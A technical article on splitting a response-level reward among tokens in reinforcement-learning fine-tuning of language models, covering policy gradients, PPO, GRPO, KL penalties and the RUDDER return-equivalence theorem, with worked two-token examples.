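# Splitting a response-level reward among tokens: allocation rules and what has been proved about them

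## How a language model learns from one score per response

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number that rates the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high number. Developers use it in the later stages of training large language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, and either a checking program or a reward model (a second model trained on human judgements) returns one score for the whole response. For example, a mathematics answer might receive 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

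A language model writes a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training can only raise or lower the probability of individual tokens. Researchers call the problem of connecting the response's single score to these many choices the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution credits every token with the full score. Many newer methods use an allocation rule, which turns the single score into separate credit for each token, and their designers often claim that the split leaves the best possible policy unchanged. This mathematical claim depends on a few facts about the ordinary case, where the score is not split.

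### Token generation as a decision process

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its states, actions, rewards, and a rule for which state comes next. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out the version for language models. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token to the prefix. Every reward is zero until the model writes a special end token, when it receives the whole sequence-level reward $R$. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up, with responses also ending if they reach a maximum length, and does not discount later rewards. The policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over the next token for each prefix.

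Transitions are deterministic when the model writes all the text itself. When it calls tools, their replies also enter the prefix, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats those transitions as random.

A two-token response is enough to check most of the theory by hand. Let the first token be A or B and the second C or D. The response AC earns 1, AD earns 0.2, and BC and BD earn 0.5 each. The value of a prefix is the expected reward for the whole response if the current policy continues from there. For a policy that picks every token with equal probability, the value is 0.55 at the start, 0.6 after A and 0.5 after B. The best policy always writes AC. The choice of second token changes the reward by 0.8 after A but has no effect after B.

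### The policy gradient

A response is a sequence of tokens $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, and $h_t$ is the prefix before token $t$. A policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns the response probability $\pi_\theta(y) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$.

Differentiating $J$ directly produces a sum over all possible responses, far too many to enumerate. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns that sum back into an average over responses that the model actually writes:

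$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The last step holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the transitions add no term to the gradient, because appending a token does not depend on $\theta$. The vector $g_t$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. To estimate the gradient, one samples responses, sums $g_t$ over the tokens of each response, multiplies each sum by that response's reward, and averages the results. This is the REINFORCE method of Williams (1992), from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

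In the two-token example, let a single parameter control the first choice, with the probability of A equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the uniform policy $g_1$ is then $+0.5$ if the model writes A and $-0.5$ if it writes B. The true gradient is the difference between the two values, 0.1, times the slope of the curve, 0.25, which makes 0.025. REINFORCE gets there on average, although single samples land a long way off:

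| Response | Reward $R$ | $R \cdot g_1$ | $(R - 0.55) \cdot g_1$ | $(R - \text{value after first token}) \cdot g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| AD | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.175 | −0.2 |
| BC | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| BD | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

### Subtracting a baseline

The fourth column subtracts a baseline, here the average reward of 0.55, before multiplying. The average update stays at 0.025 while its variance falls almost fivefold. The reason is short. If the prefix already determines the baseline $b$, then

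$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\, g_t \mid h_t] = b \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t) = b\, \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so a push that is equally strong for all of them cancels.

The last column shows what goes wrong when $b$ depends on the token being judged. Subtracting 0.6 after A and 0.5 after B removes exactly the difference between A and B, so the average update is zero and only noise remains. The same two numbers are a good baseline for the *second* token, because the first token is then part of the prefix.

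Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, state the general rule for choosing a multiplier on $g_t$ that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The multiplier may be a first term minus a baseline. The first term may depend on anything, including later tokens, as long as its expected value, given the prefix and the token, equals the expected reward from that point. The baseline may depend only on what came before the token. These conditions are sufficient, but some multipliers that violate them also leave the expected gradient unchanged, and each such case needs its own argument.

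### Dropping rewards paid earlier

Suppose now that the reward arrives in pieces $r_1, \dots, r_T$ that add up to $R$. The formula above multiplies every $g_t$ by the full sum. The reward-to-go version keeps only the pieces from the current token onwards:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\Big].$$

Shen and colleagues prove this with the same baseline argument. Given the prefix, the rewards for earlier tokens are a fixed number, so their product with $g_t$ averages to zero. Dropping them changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value.

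With a single reward at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, and every token has the same reward-to-go, $R$. When an allocation rule moves reward to earlier positions, an earlier reward can be dropped from a token's update only if it does not depend on that token. A rule that waits for the finished response can violate this condition. Suppose a rule assigns the entire reward to the first token once the response is complete. The total is right for every response, but the second token's reward-to-go is zero, so the model never learns to prefer C to D. It learns to write A, then chooses between C and D with equal probability, and its expected reward stalls at 0.6 when 1 was available.

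### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Practical training departs from REINFORCE in several ways. Sampling responses is expensive, so a trainer takes several update steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handles this with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)$. For each token it maximizes

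$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token did than the policy's average from that prefix, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once the ratio has moved past the limit in the direction that $A_t$ favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

PPO computes advantages using a learned value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from a prefix. It usually does this with the 2015 method of Schulman and colleagues, which, without discounting, computes the one-step errors $\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$ and sets $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus $V(h_t)$, which gives a correct gradient on average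 however inaccurate the network is. Smaller values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise but let the network's errors affect the gradient. Changes in predicted value from token to token already give different tokens different credit.

The token-level ratio only partly corrects for sampling from an older policy. Han and Hu observe that it adjusts the choice of token while the prefixes still come from the older policy, so the update follows a surrogate objective that approximates $J$ only near that policy. They also show that the baseline argument fails when the ratio is limited. Suppose the uniform policy wrote the batch and the current one writes A with probability 0.6. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, $g_1$ is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and the weighted average is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, as the argument requires. With clipped weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the average is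 −0.05. Adding 1 to every reward should then have no effect on the average update, but it pushes the model away from A.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value network. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

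inside PPO's clipped objective (which here also divides each response's sum by its length). The saving is considerable, since Shen and colleagues put the cost of the value network at roughly a doubling of memory and compute.

The group mean contains the response's own reward, so it is not strictly a valid baseline. Han and Hu show that this is harmless in the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, because the update equals the one with a proper baseline, the mean of the *other* responses, times $(G-1)/G$, and the learning rate absorbs that factor. With groups of two at the uniform policy, subtracting the mean alone gives an average first-token update of 0.0125, half the true gradient, as the factor predicts. Also dividing by the standard deviation turns every pair of unequal rewards into +1 and −1. A pair of AC and BC then pushes toward A as hard as a pair of AD and BC pushes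 toward B, and such pairs are equally common, so the average update to the first token is zero. In large groups, such as the groups of 64 that DeepSeek used, the standard deviation is nearly constant for a given prompt, so dividing by it is close to a plain rescaling.

Most of these systems can also carry a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the modified reward

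$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

whose second term has as its average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, times $\beta$. They wanted to keep some variety in the output and to stop the policy from wandering into text on which the reward model was unreliable. The logarithm splits into one term per token, so PPO implementations commonly charge each token its own share and add the response's score at the last token. These charges depend only on the prefix and the token just written, and the reward-to-go argument covers them. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and keeps it out of the reward. Some recent work drops it: *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta$ to zero.

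The KL penalty changes which policy is best. The optimal policy now gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$. In the two-token example with a uniform reference, it writes AC about 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 52% at $\beta = 0.5$. A theorem about the policy with the highest expected reward therefore may not apply to a run with a KL penalty.

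### Why researchers want finer credit

Responses have become long. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to the end of July 2026, gives these typical figures:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
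| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang objects that, in a long tool-using run, choosing the right API gets no more credit than formatting the output, and if the model makes a wrong tool call on the third turn, GRPO penalizes dozens of sound later actions just as much as the mistake.

The two-token example has the same problem. When the model writes AD, the reward of 0.2 is below average, so the update makes both tokens less likely, even though A was the right first token and only D was a mistake. When it writes BC, the reward is 0.05 below average, so the update makes C slightly less likely after B, even though C and D are equally good there. If it later writes BD, the update shifts probability back from D to C. Because the second token after B doesn't affect the reward, its updates are only noise, and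 a baseline equal to the value of the prefix B, 0.5, would reduce them to zero.

How fast the noise grows with length is less clear than some papers suggest. Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the variance scales badly with the horizon, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. Zhang rejects any universal multiplier based on length, since the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' gradients correlate. That position is safer than Zhang's estimate, earlier in the same survey, that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse in a run of 100 turns than in a single turn. Uniform credit can work on long responses. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, which averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME.

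With a valid baseline and fresh samples, giving every token the full reward produces the correct gradient on average. The objection to this method is that its gradient estimates are noisy, so a given improvement needs more samples and computation. An allocation rule that only removes noise helps without any downside, but one that also shifts the average update may train the model toward something other than AC, and this can't be detected by checking that the variance fell.

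## What an allocation rule is, and what it can mean to preserve the optimal policy

Papers often call what an allocation rule does "redistribution", but they use the word for three different calculations. A rule can split the reward into amounts for individual tokens, add a bonus to the reward, or leave the reward unchanged and multiply each token's part of the update by a weight. Zhang warns of a similar problem with the word "credit", which can mean a token's predictive value, plausibility, information gain or causal contribution.

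### Splitting, adding and weighting

A split replaces $R$ with token rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R(y) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the prompt. A rule with this property is sum-preserving. In the two-token example, one way to split AC's reward of 1 is to pay 0.6 for A, which is the value of the prefix A under the uniform policy, and the remaining 0.4 for C. Each token's update then uses its reward-to-go, so the multipliers on $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 1 and 0.4. A rule could also pay only 0.05 for A, its gain over the starting value of 0.55. The total for AC falls to 0.45, but the rule is still sum-preserving because every response to the prompt loses the same 0.55.

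A bonus comes on top of the reward, and it can change the total by different amounts for different responses:

$$R'(y) = R(y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t.$$

The bonus may be negative. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.4 for writing A. The token rewards of AC become −0.4 and 1, which add up to 0.6, and AC is still the best response because BC and BD each total 0.5. If the designer subtracted 0.6 instead, AC would total 0.4, and the best policy would start with B.

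Bonuses have also changed the best policy in practice. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

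Any split of the reward can also be described as adding bonuses that sum to zero across the response. For example, moving 0.6 of AC's reward from C to A adds 0.6 at A and subtracts 0.6 at C. The useful test is therefore whether the total reward changes by more than a constant. Potential-based shaping adds the change in a fixed function of the state at each step. This looks like a bonus, but it changes the total by only a constant if the function is zero at the end of every response.

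Weighting involves no payments. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes the update for one response as

$$A(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, g_t, \qquad w_t \ge 0,$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response. In *ARCA* the weights add up to 1, while many other methods make them average 1. With a baseline of 0.55, AC has an advantage of 0.45, and weights of 1.5 and 0.5 turn this into multipliers of 0.675 for A and 0.225 for C.

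Lafuente-Mercado calls this credit redistribution, but notes that it leaves the reward signal unchanged and biases the gradient relative to uniform weights. *MemCalib* (2026) and *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) also describe their weights as redistributing an advantage, because the average over the response stays the same. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) say more precisely that a similar rule conserves the average multiplier within each action, "not the gradient direction or norm".

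A rule can keep the average multiplier without keeping the total reward. With the plain reward of 1 and the same weights, the multipliers for AC are 1.5 and 0.5. For these to be the rewards-to-go, a rule would have to assign 1 to A and 0.5 to C, a total of 1.5. Under a split that keeps the total at $R$, the first token's reward-to-go is always $R$.

The same measurement has different effects when used as a bonus and when used as a weight. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's next-token distribution has moved from that of a reference model. It uses this distance as a weight because a penalty in the loss would pull the model back towards the reference. The difference is clearest when all the responses in a group receive the same score. Their advantages are then zero, so weighting them has no effect, but a penalty would still change the policy.

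### Broadcasting and equal shares

Standard GRPO and REINFORCE broadcast: they multiply every token's $g_t$ by the full advantage or reward. It is tempting to describe this as sharing the reward equally, but an equal split pays each token $R/T$, and the reward-to-go then shrinks along the response as $R\,(T-t+1)/T$. Uniform weights that add up to 1 give a third result. For AC, with no baseline, the multipliers are:

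| Rule | On A | On C |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split, with reward-to-go | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uniform weights of $1/T$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Uniform weights simply rescale the broadcast update if all responses have the same length. When lengths differ, a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the credit it would get in a 100-token response with the same advantage.

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules on conversations, where the unit of credit is a turn. Its baseline "Share along Trajectory" is broadcasting. Its "Uniform Decomposition" draws random shares that add up to 1, so the turns' shares are equal only on average. The paper's own rule, Norm-ITPO, gives each turn a score and sets the shares with a softmax over the scores, so the shares approach equality as the softmax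 temperature rises.

The GRPO and leave-one-out versions of Norm-ITPO update each turn using only that turn's share of the reward, compared with the same turn's share in other conversations. The PPO version also counts the shares of later turns. The same split can therefore produce different updates, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify which token rewards enter each token's update.

### Five meanings of "preserves the optimal policy"

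Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected original reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J'(\pi)$ its expected total after the rule has changed the rewards. A claim that the rule preserves the optimal policy can mean any of the following:

| Claim | Condition | What follows without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same expected reward | $J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + c$ for every policy | Same optimal policies; near-optimality |
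| Same optimal policies | $J'$ and $J$ have the same maximizers | None of the other claims |
| Near-optimality | A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best under $J'$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best under $J$, for every $\epsilon$ | Every optimal policy under $J'$ is optimal under $J$ |
| Same gradient | The expected update equals $\nabla J$ at every policy | Same resting points |
| Same resting points | Training settles at the same policies, where the expected update is zero and small disturbances die out | None of the other claims |

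Expected reward, optimal policies and near-optimality are properties of the rewards, while the gradient and the fixed points are properties of the update. Weighting does not change the reward, so $J' = J$ and the first three are preserved automatically, even if training changes.

#### From expected reward to optimal policies

Adding the same constant to every policy's expected reward does not change the order of the policies or the gaps between them. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument with a constant of zero, and calls two problems return-equivalent when every policy has the same expected reward in both. *RED* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. For potential-based shaping, Klassen points out that the same shift in values applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

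The reverse implication fails when the designer subtracts 0.4 from the reward for writing A. AC remains the best response, but a policy that always writes B is now only 0.1 short of the best total, compared with 0.5 under the original rewards. A training run that stops within 0.1 of the best new total may therefore miss half of the original reward available. The subtraction also changes the gradient. Under the uniform policy, the expected reward after A is originally 0.1 higher than after B, but the subtraction makes it 0.3 lower, so the first update makes B more likely.

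*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines exactly which changes to a reward function preserve which properties. It assumes discounted rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Setting aside transitions that can never occur, the only changes that preserve the return of every full trajectory are potential-based, with a potential of zero at the start. Preferences between lotteries over trajectories are also preserved when the potential is the same at every starting state, and when the reward is multiplied by a positive number. Many more changes preserve the set of optimal policies, because they only have to keep the same actions best in each state. Skalse and colleagues add that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, since reinforcement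 learning often fails to find a global optimum.

With a KL penalty, even the optimal policy can change. For a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.5$, the best penalized policy writes B first 38% of the time under the original rewards and 58% of the time when writing A lowers the reward by 0.4. Adding a constant to the reward of every response does not change the optimal policy.

#### From rewards to updates

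Preserving the expected reward guarantees the correct gradient only if the update follows the gradient of $J'$. An equal split with reward-to-go can fail this condition. It leaves every response's total unchanged, so $J' = J$. But after A, choosing C over D raises the reward by 0.8 and the second token's reward-to-go by only 0.4. At the uniform policy, the expected update to that choice is 0.05, while the true gradient is 0.1.

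In this small example the damage is slight. If each prefix has its own parameters, halving the update to the second token slows learning but does not change the points where it settles, so a rule can change the gradient without changing those points. The earlier rule that gives the whole reward to the first token does more harm. It also leaves $J'$ equal to $J$, but training stalls before reaching the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that the points where learning settles may not be optimal policies, even though their redistribution keeps the optimal policies the same.

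Multipliers that give the correct gradient may still not preserve the expected reward when used as token rewards. Suppose the multiplier for each token is $R$ minus the value of its prefix, recomputed whenever the policy changes. The expected update is exactly $\nabla J$. But these multipliers average zero under every policy, so as token rewards they would give every policy the same expected reward.

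Two sets of rewards can also have the same resting points but different optimal policies. Neural networks share parameters between prefixes. In an extreme case, a single parameter sets both the probability of A and the probability of C to $p$. The expected reward is then $0.5 - 0.3p + 0.8p^2$, and training settles at one of two ends, always writing BD for a reward of 0.5 or always writing AC for a reward of 1. Subtracting 0.6 from the reward whenever A is written leaves both ends stable but makes BD the better one. Even with the original rewards, a run that starts with $p$ below about 0.19 drifts to BD, the worse end, and a rule that preserves the resting points preserves this one too.

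A stricter claim than any of these is that the learner makes the same updates throughout training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for learners that store an estimated value for each action, potential-based shaping gives the same updates as starting from different initial values. Language models trained by policy gradients are a different kind of learner, so this proof does not cover them.

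### Prefix-only and whole-response quantities

Whether a claim about rewards carries over to updates depends largely on when the rule can compute each token's reward. A token reward is prefix-only if the rule can compute it without using any later token, and whole-response if the rule needs the finished response.

Assigning 0.6 to A is prefix-only, because the amount is the same whether C or D follows. An equal split is whole-response, because it assigns A 0.5 in AC and 0.1 in AD. The second token's reward-to-go excludes A's share, and with it half of the difference between C and D, so the update to the second token was half its proper size.

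With prefix-only token rewards, a token's update can leave out the rewards of earlier tokens. If the split also preserves the sum, the samples come from the current policy, and each update uses the full reward-to-go, then all five claims hold. Token rewards that depend on the whole response need a separate argument before earlier rewards can be left out. Multiplying every token's update by the total reward is safe, but it is the same as broadcasting, so the split has no effect.

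In designing RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred rewarding each step with the change in a running prediction of the final return to using integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a prediction back to the inputs that produced it. Both alternatives use information from later in the sequence, and the resulting rewards may depend on more than the current state and action.

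Normalization can turn a prefix-only score into a whole-response weight. Lafuente-Mercado tests a scheme that scores each token by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and divides that score by the sum over the response. Suppose the model writes A with probability 0.5, then either C with probability 0.9 or D with probability 0.1. The surprisal of A is 0.69 in both responses, but its weight is 0.87 in AC and 0.23 in AD because the weight also depends on the token written after A.

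Most of the proofs about allocation rules, and most of the gaps in them, depend on this distinction. The table below applies it to the main rules. Lafuente-Mercado's review also describes SCAR, which attributes a response's score to its tokens; VinePPO, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling continuations; and RTO and PRIME, which learn token rewards from preferences or outcomes.

| Operation | Rule | Credit for one token or turn | Information used |
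|---|---|---|---|
| None | Broadcasting, as in REINFORCE and GRPO | The full reward or advantage | Whole-response |
| Split | Equal split | $R/T$ | Whole-response |
| Split | Norm-ITPO, from Wang and colleagues | A softmax share of $R$ for each turn | Whole-response |
| Split | SCAR | A share based on Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint payoff | Whole-response |
| Split | RUDDER, from Arjona-Medina and colleagues | The change in predicted return | Prefix-only in the preferred version |
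| Split | *RED* | The change in the reward model's score, mixed with the sequence-level reward | Prefix-only |
| Split | Value differences, from a value network or VinePPO | The change in estimated value | Prefix-only |
| Split, then weight | FACTOR, from Ma and colleagues | The change in value for each action, then weights within the action | Prefix-only across actions; the finished action and later feedback within it |
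| Bonus | Potential-based shaping | The change in a fixed function of the prefix | Prefix-only |
| Bonus | KL penalty in the reward | $-\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model | Prefix-only |
| Bonus | RTO and PRIME | The log-ratio of a separately trained model to a reference model | Prefix-only |
| Weight | Adapter residual, from Lafuente-Mercado | More weight where fine-tuning changes the model's internal state most | Whole-response, through normalization |
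| Weight | TIDE, from Zhang and colleagues | For good responses, more weight on uncertain tokens far from the reference model | Whole-response, through normalization |
| Weight | *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | More weight on tokens more relevant to a given reward than the response's average | Whole-response |

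## Redistribution that keeps the total reward: the RUDDER theorem and its limits

Several recent methods for language models justify their token rewards with a theorem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved for RUDDER in 2018. The theorem is correct and has a one-line proof, but it concerns only the rewards. A split that preserves their sum can still do harm when the learner turns token rewards into updates.

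### Return equivalence

RUDDER addresses problems in which the reward arrives long after the actions that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues wanted to give the reward when those actions happen, but a reward given this way may depend on more than the current state and action, which an ordinary Markov decision process does not allow. They therefore defined a sequence-Markov decision process, in which the reward may depend on anything in the sequence. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the policy depends only on the current state.

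Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return (total reward) in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every sequence of states and actions. A reward redistribution is a fixed procedure that spreads each sequence's return, or expected return, over its steps without changing the sum. According to the theorem, a redistribution leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

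For a language model, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ writes response $y$. Changing the rewards does not affect this probability. If the token rewards of every response add up to $R(y)$, then

$$J'(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y) = J(\pi).$$

If the token rewards add up to the response's reward, every policy keeps its expected reward, so the optimal policies stay the same. The proof doesn't depend on how large each token's reward is or on when the rule can compute it. The theorem covers both an equal split and a rule that gives the whole reward to the first token.

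### The optimal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one of these redistributions optimal if the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every state and action. The learner can then judge an action by its own reward alone. "Optimal" here describes the redistribution and doesn't imply that the policy is optimal.

Write $q(h_t, y_t)$ for the action value, the expected sequence-level reward if the model writes $y_t$ after prefix $h_t$ and then continues with its current policy. For a given policy, a redistribution is optimal exactly when

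$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, h_t, y_t] = q(h_t, y_t) - q(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}),$$

where the subtracted term is zero for the first token. To see why, take the expected total reward once the model has written token $t$. Because the split preserves the total, this is $q(h_t, y_t)$. It is also the sum of the expected rewards up to token $t$ plus the expected later rewards. If the later rewards average zero, the rewards so far must add up to $q(h_t, y_t)$, and subtracting the same equation for the previous token gives the formula. In the other direction, differences of action values cancel when added up, so the expected later rewards are zero.

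The proof assumes that the expected reward at each step depends only on the current and previous state-action pairs, a property the paper calls second-order Markov. Once the current state and action are known, the earlier history therefore adds no information about later rewards.

In the two-token example with a uniform policy, the optimal redistribution assigns a reward of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B. After A, it assigns 0.4 to C and −0.4 to D, and after B, it assigns 0 to both. The second reward averages zero after either first token, and every response keeps its original total. The update for the first token can therefore use that token's reward alone. Multiplying $g_1$ by 0.6 for A or 0.5 for B gives an average update of 0.025, which is the true gradient.

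### Why the Bellman equation can fail

The Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next action. It requires an immediate reward that depends only on the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution generally violates this requirement.

Suppose an agent chooses action *a* or *b*, then lands in state X, where the reward is 1, or state Y, where it is 0. The probability of reaching X is 0.8 after *a* and 0.4 after *b*. The optimal redistribution assigns 0.8 to *a* and 0.4 to *b*, so arriving at X must add 0.2 after *a* and 0.6 after *b*. The redistributed reward at X therefore depends on the earlier action, which state X does not record. If X and Y each had a fixed redistributed reward, both rewards would have to be zero to average zero after each action, and the totals of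 individual episodes would then be wrong.

The published proof uses the same idea in matrix form, but one of its steps has a gap. It rules out giving all the reward at the first step because all policies would then have the same expected return. That is true only if the first-step reward doesn't depend on the first action. In this example, giving 0.8 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and nothing afterwards preserves every policy's expected return, though not the total reward of each episode.

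The problem does not arise for language models, because their state is the whole prefix, which contains the previous prefix and token. The optimal token reward therefore depends only on the current prefix and token. If the model writes all the text itself, the action value of a token is the value of the next prefix. The optimal reward for every token after the first is then $V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$, the change in value that the token causes.

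### RUDDER and Align-RUDDER in practice

The true action values are unknown, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to predict the final return at every step. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction, and a final correction adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.7 after A and 0.9 after AC, and the actual return is 1, the rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.2 for C, followed by a correction of 0.1.

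Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a grid task called Trace-Back to show how much redistribution could help. The agent makes 20 moves, and only the first two affect its reward. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing more. RUDDER needed about 1,049 episodes on average to reach 90% of the best return. Q(λ), an older method that passes reward information backwards over several steps, needed about 186,874.

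The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games. With RUDDER added, PPO learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and it finished with higher average scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time. The advantage was clearer on four games selected for their delayed rewards. The Atari runs also mixed the advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, giving more weight to the redistributed ones when the LSTM predicted returns accurately, so the results do not reflect redistribution alone.

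An LSTM needs many examples, so *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. The method turns a few successful demonstrations into sequences of events, aligns them, and scores new behaviour by how well it matches the shared pattern. Each step earns the change in this score, multiplied by a constant, and a final correction again restores the total. In a small test with two to ten training episodes, alignment detected 96% of the key events, compared with 46% for the LSTM. In the game Minecraft, the system learned from ten demonstrations to mine a diamond, which requires a long chain of preparatory steps, though it succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts.

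Patil and colleagues remark that a poor alignment may fail to speed up learning but does not change the optimal policies. The optimal policies stay the same because the final correction makes the rewards add up to the right total, however bad the scores are. This does not guarantee that the learner will find one of those policies.

### A split is either invisible or unprotected

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning". Whether this is true depends on which token rewards each update uses.

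If every token's update uses the full return, as in broadcasting, splitting the reward changes neither the average update nor the noise. GRPO computes its advantages from the totals, so the split would not change its training either. Subtracting the group mean would also remove any constant added to the totals that depends only on the prompt.

A split can therefore help only if the update leaves out some of the token rewards or counts them unequally, and the theorem does not cover such updates. RUDDER's own policy-gradient method uses only the reward of the current token. This is justified when the redistribution is optimal, but other redistributions can mislead it. Consider a rule that pays nothing for A and 1 for B, then settles the difference at the second token:

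| Response | First token reward | Second token reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AD | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| BC | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| BD | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The token rewards add up to the original reward for every response, and each one depends only on the prefix. But the first token's update compares a reward of 0 for A with 1 for B, so the model learns to write B and ends with a reward of 0.5. Leaving the whole reward at the end also counts as a redistribution, but it gives the first token no reward, so the model never learns to prefer A to B. If the model starts from the uniform policy and each prefix has its own parameters, its expected reward stops improving at 0.75.

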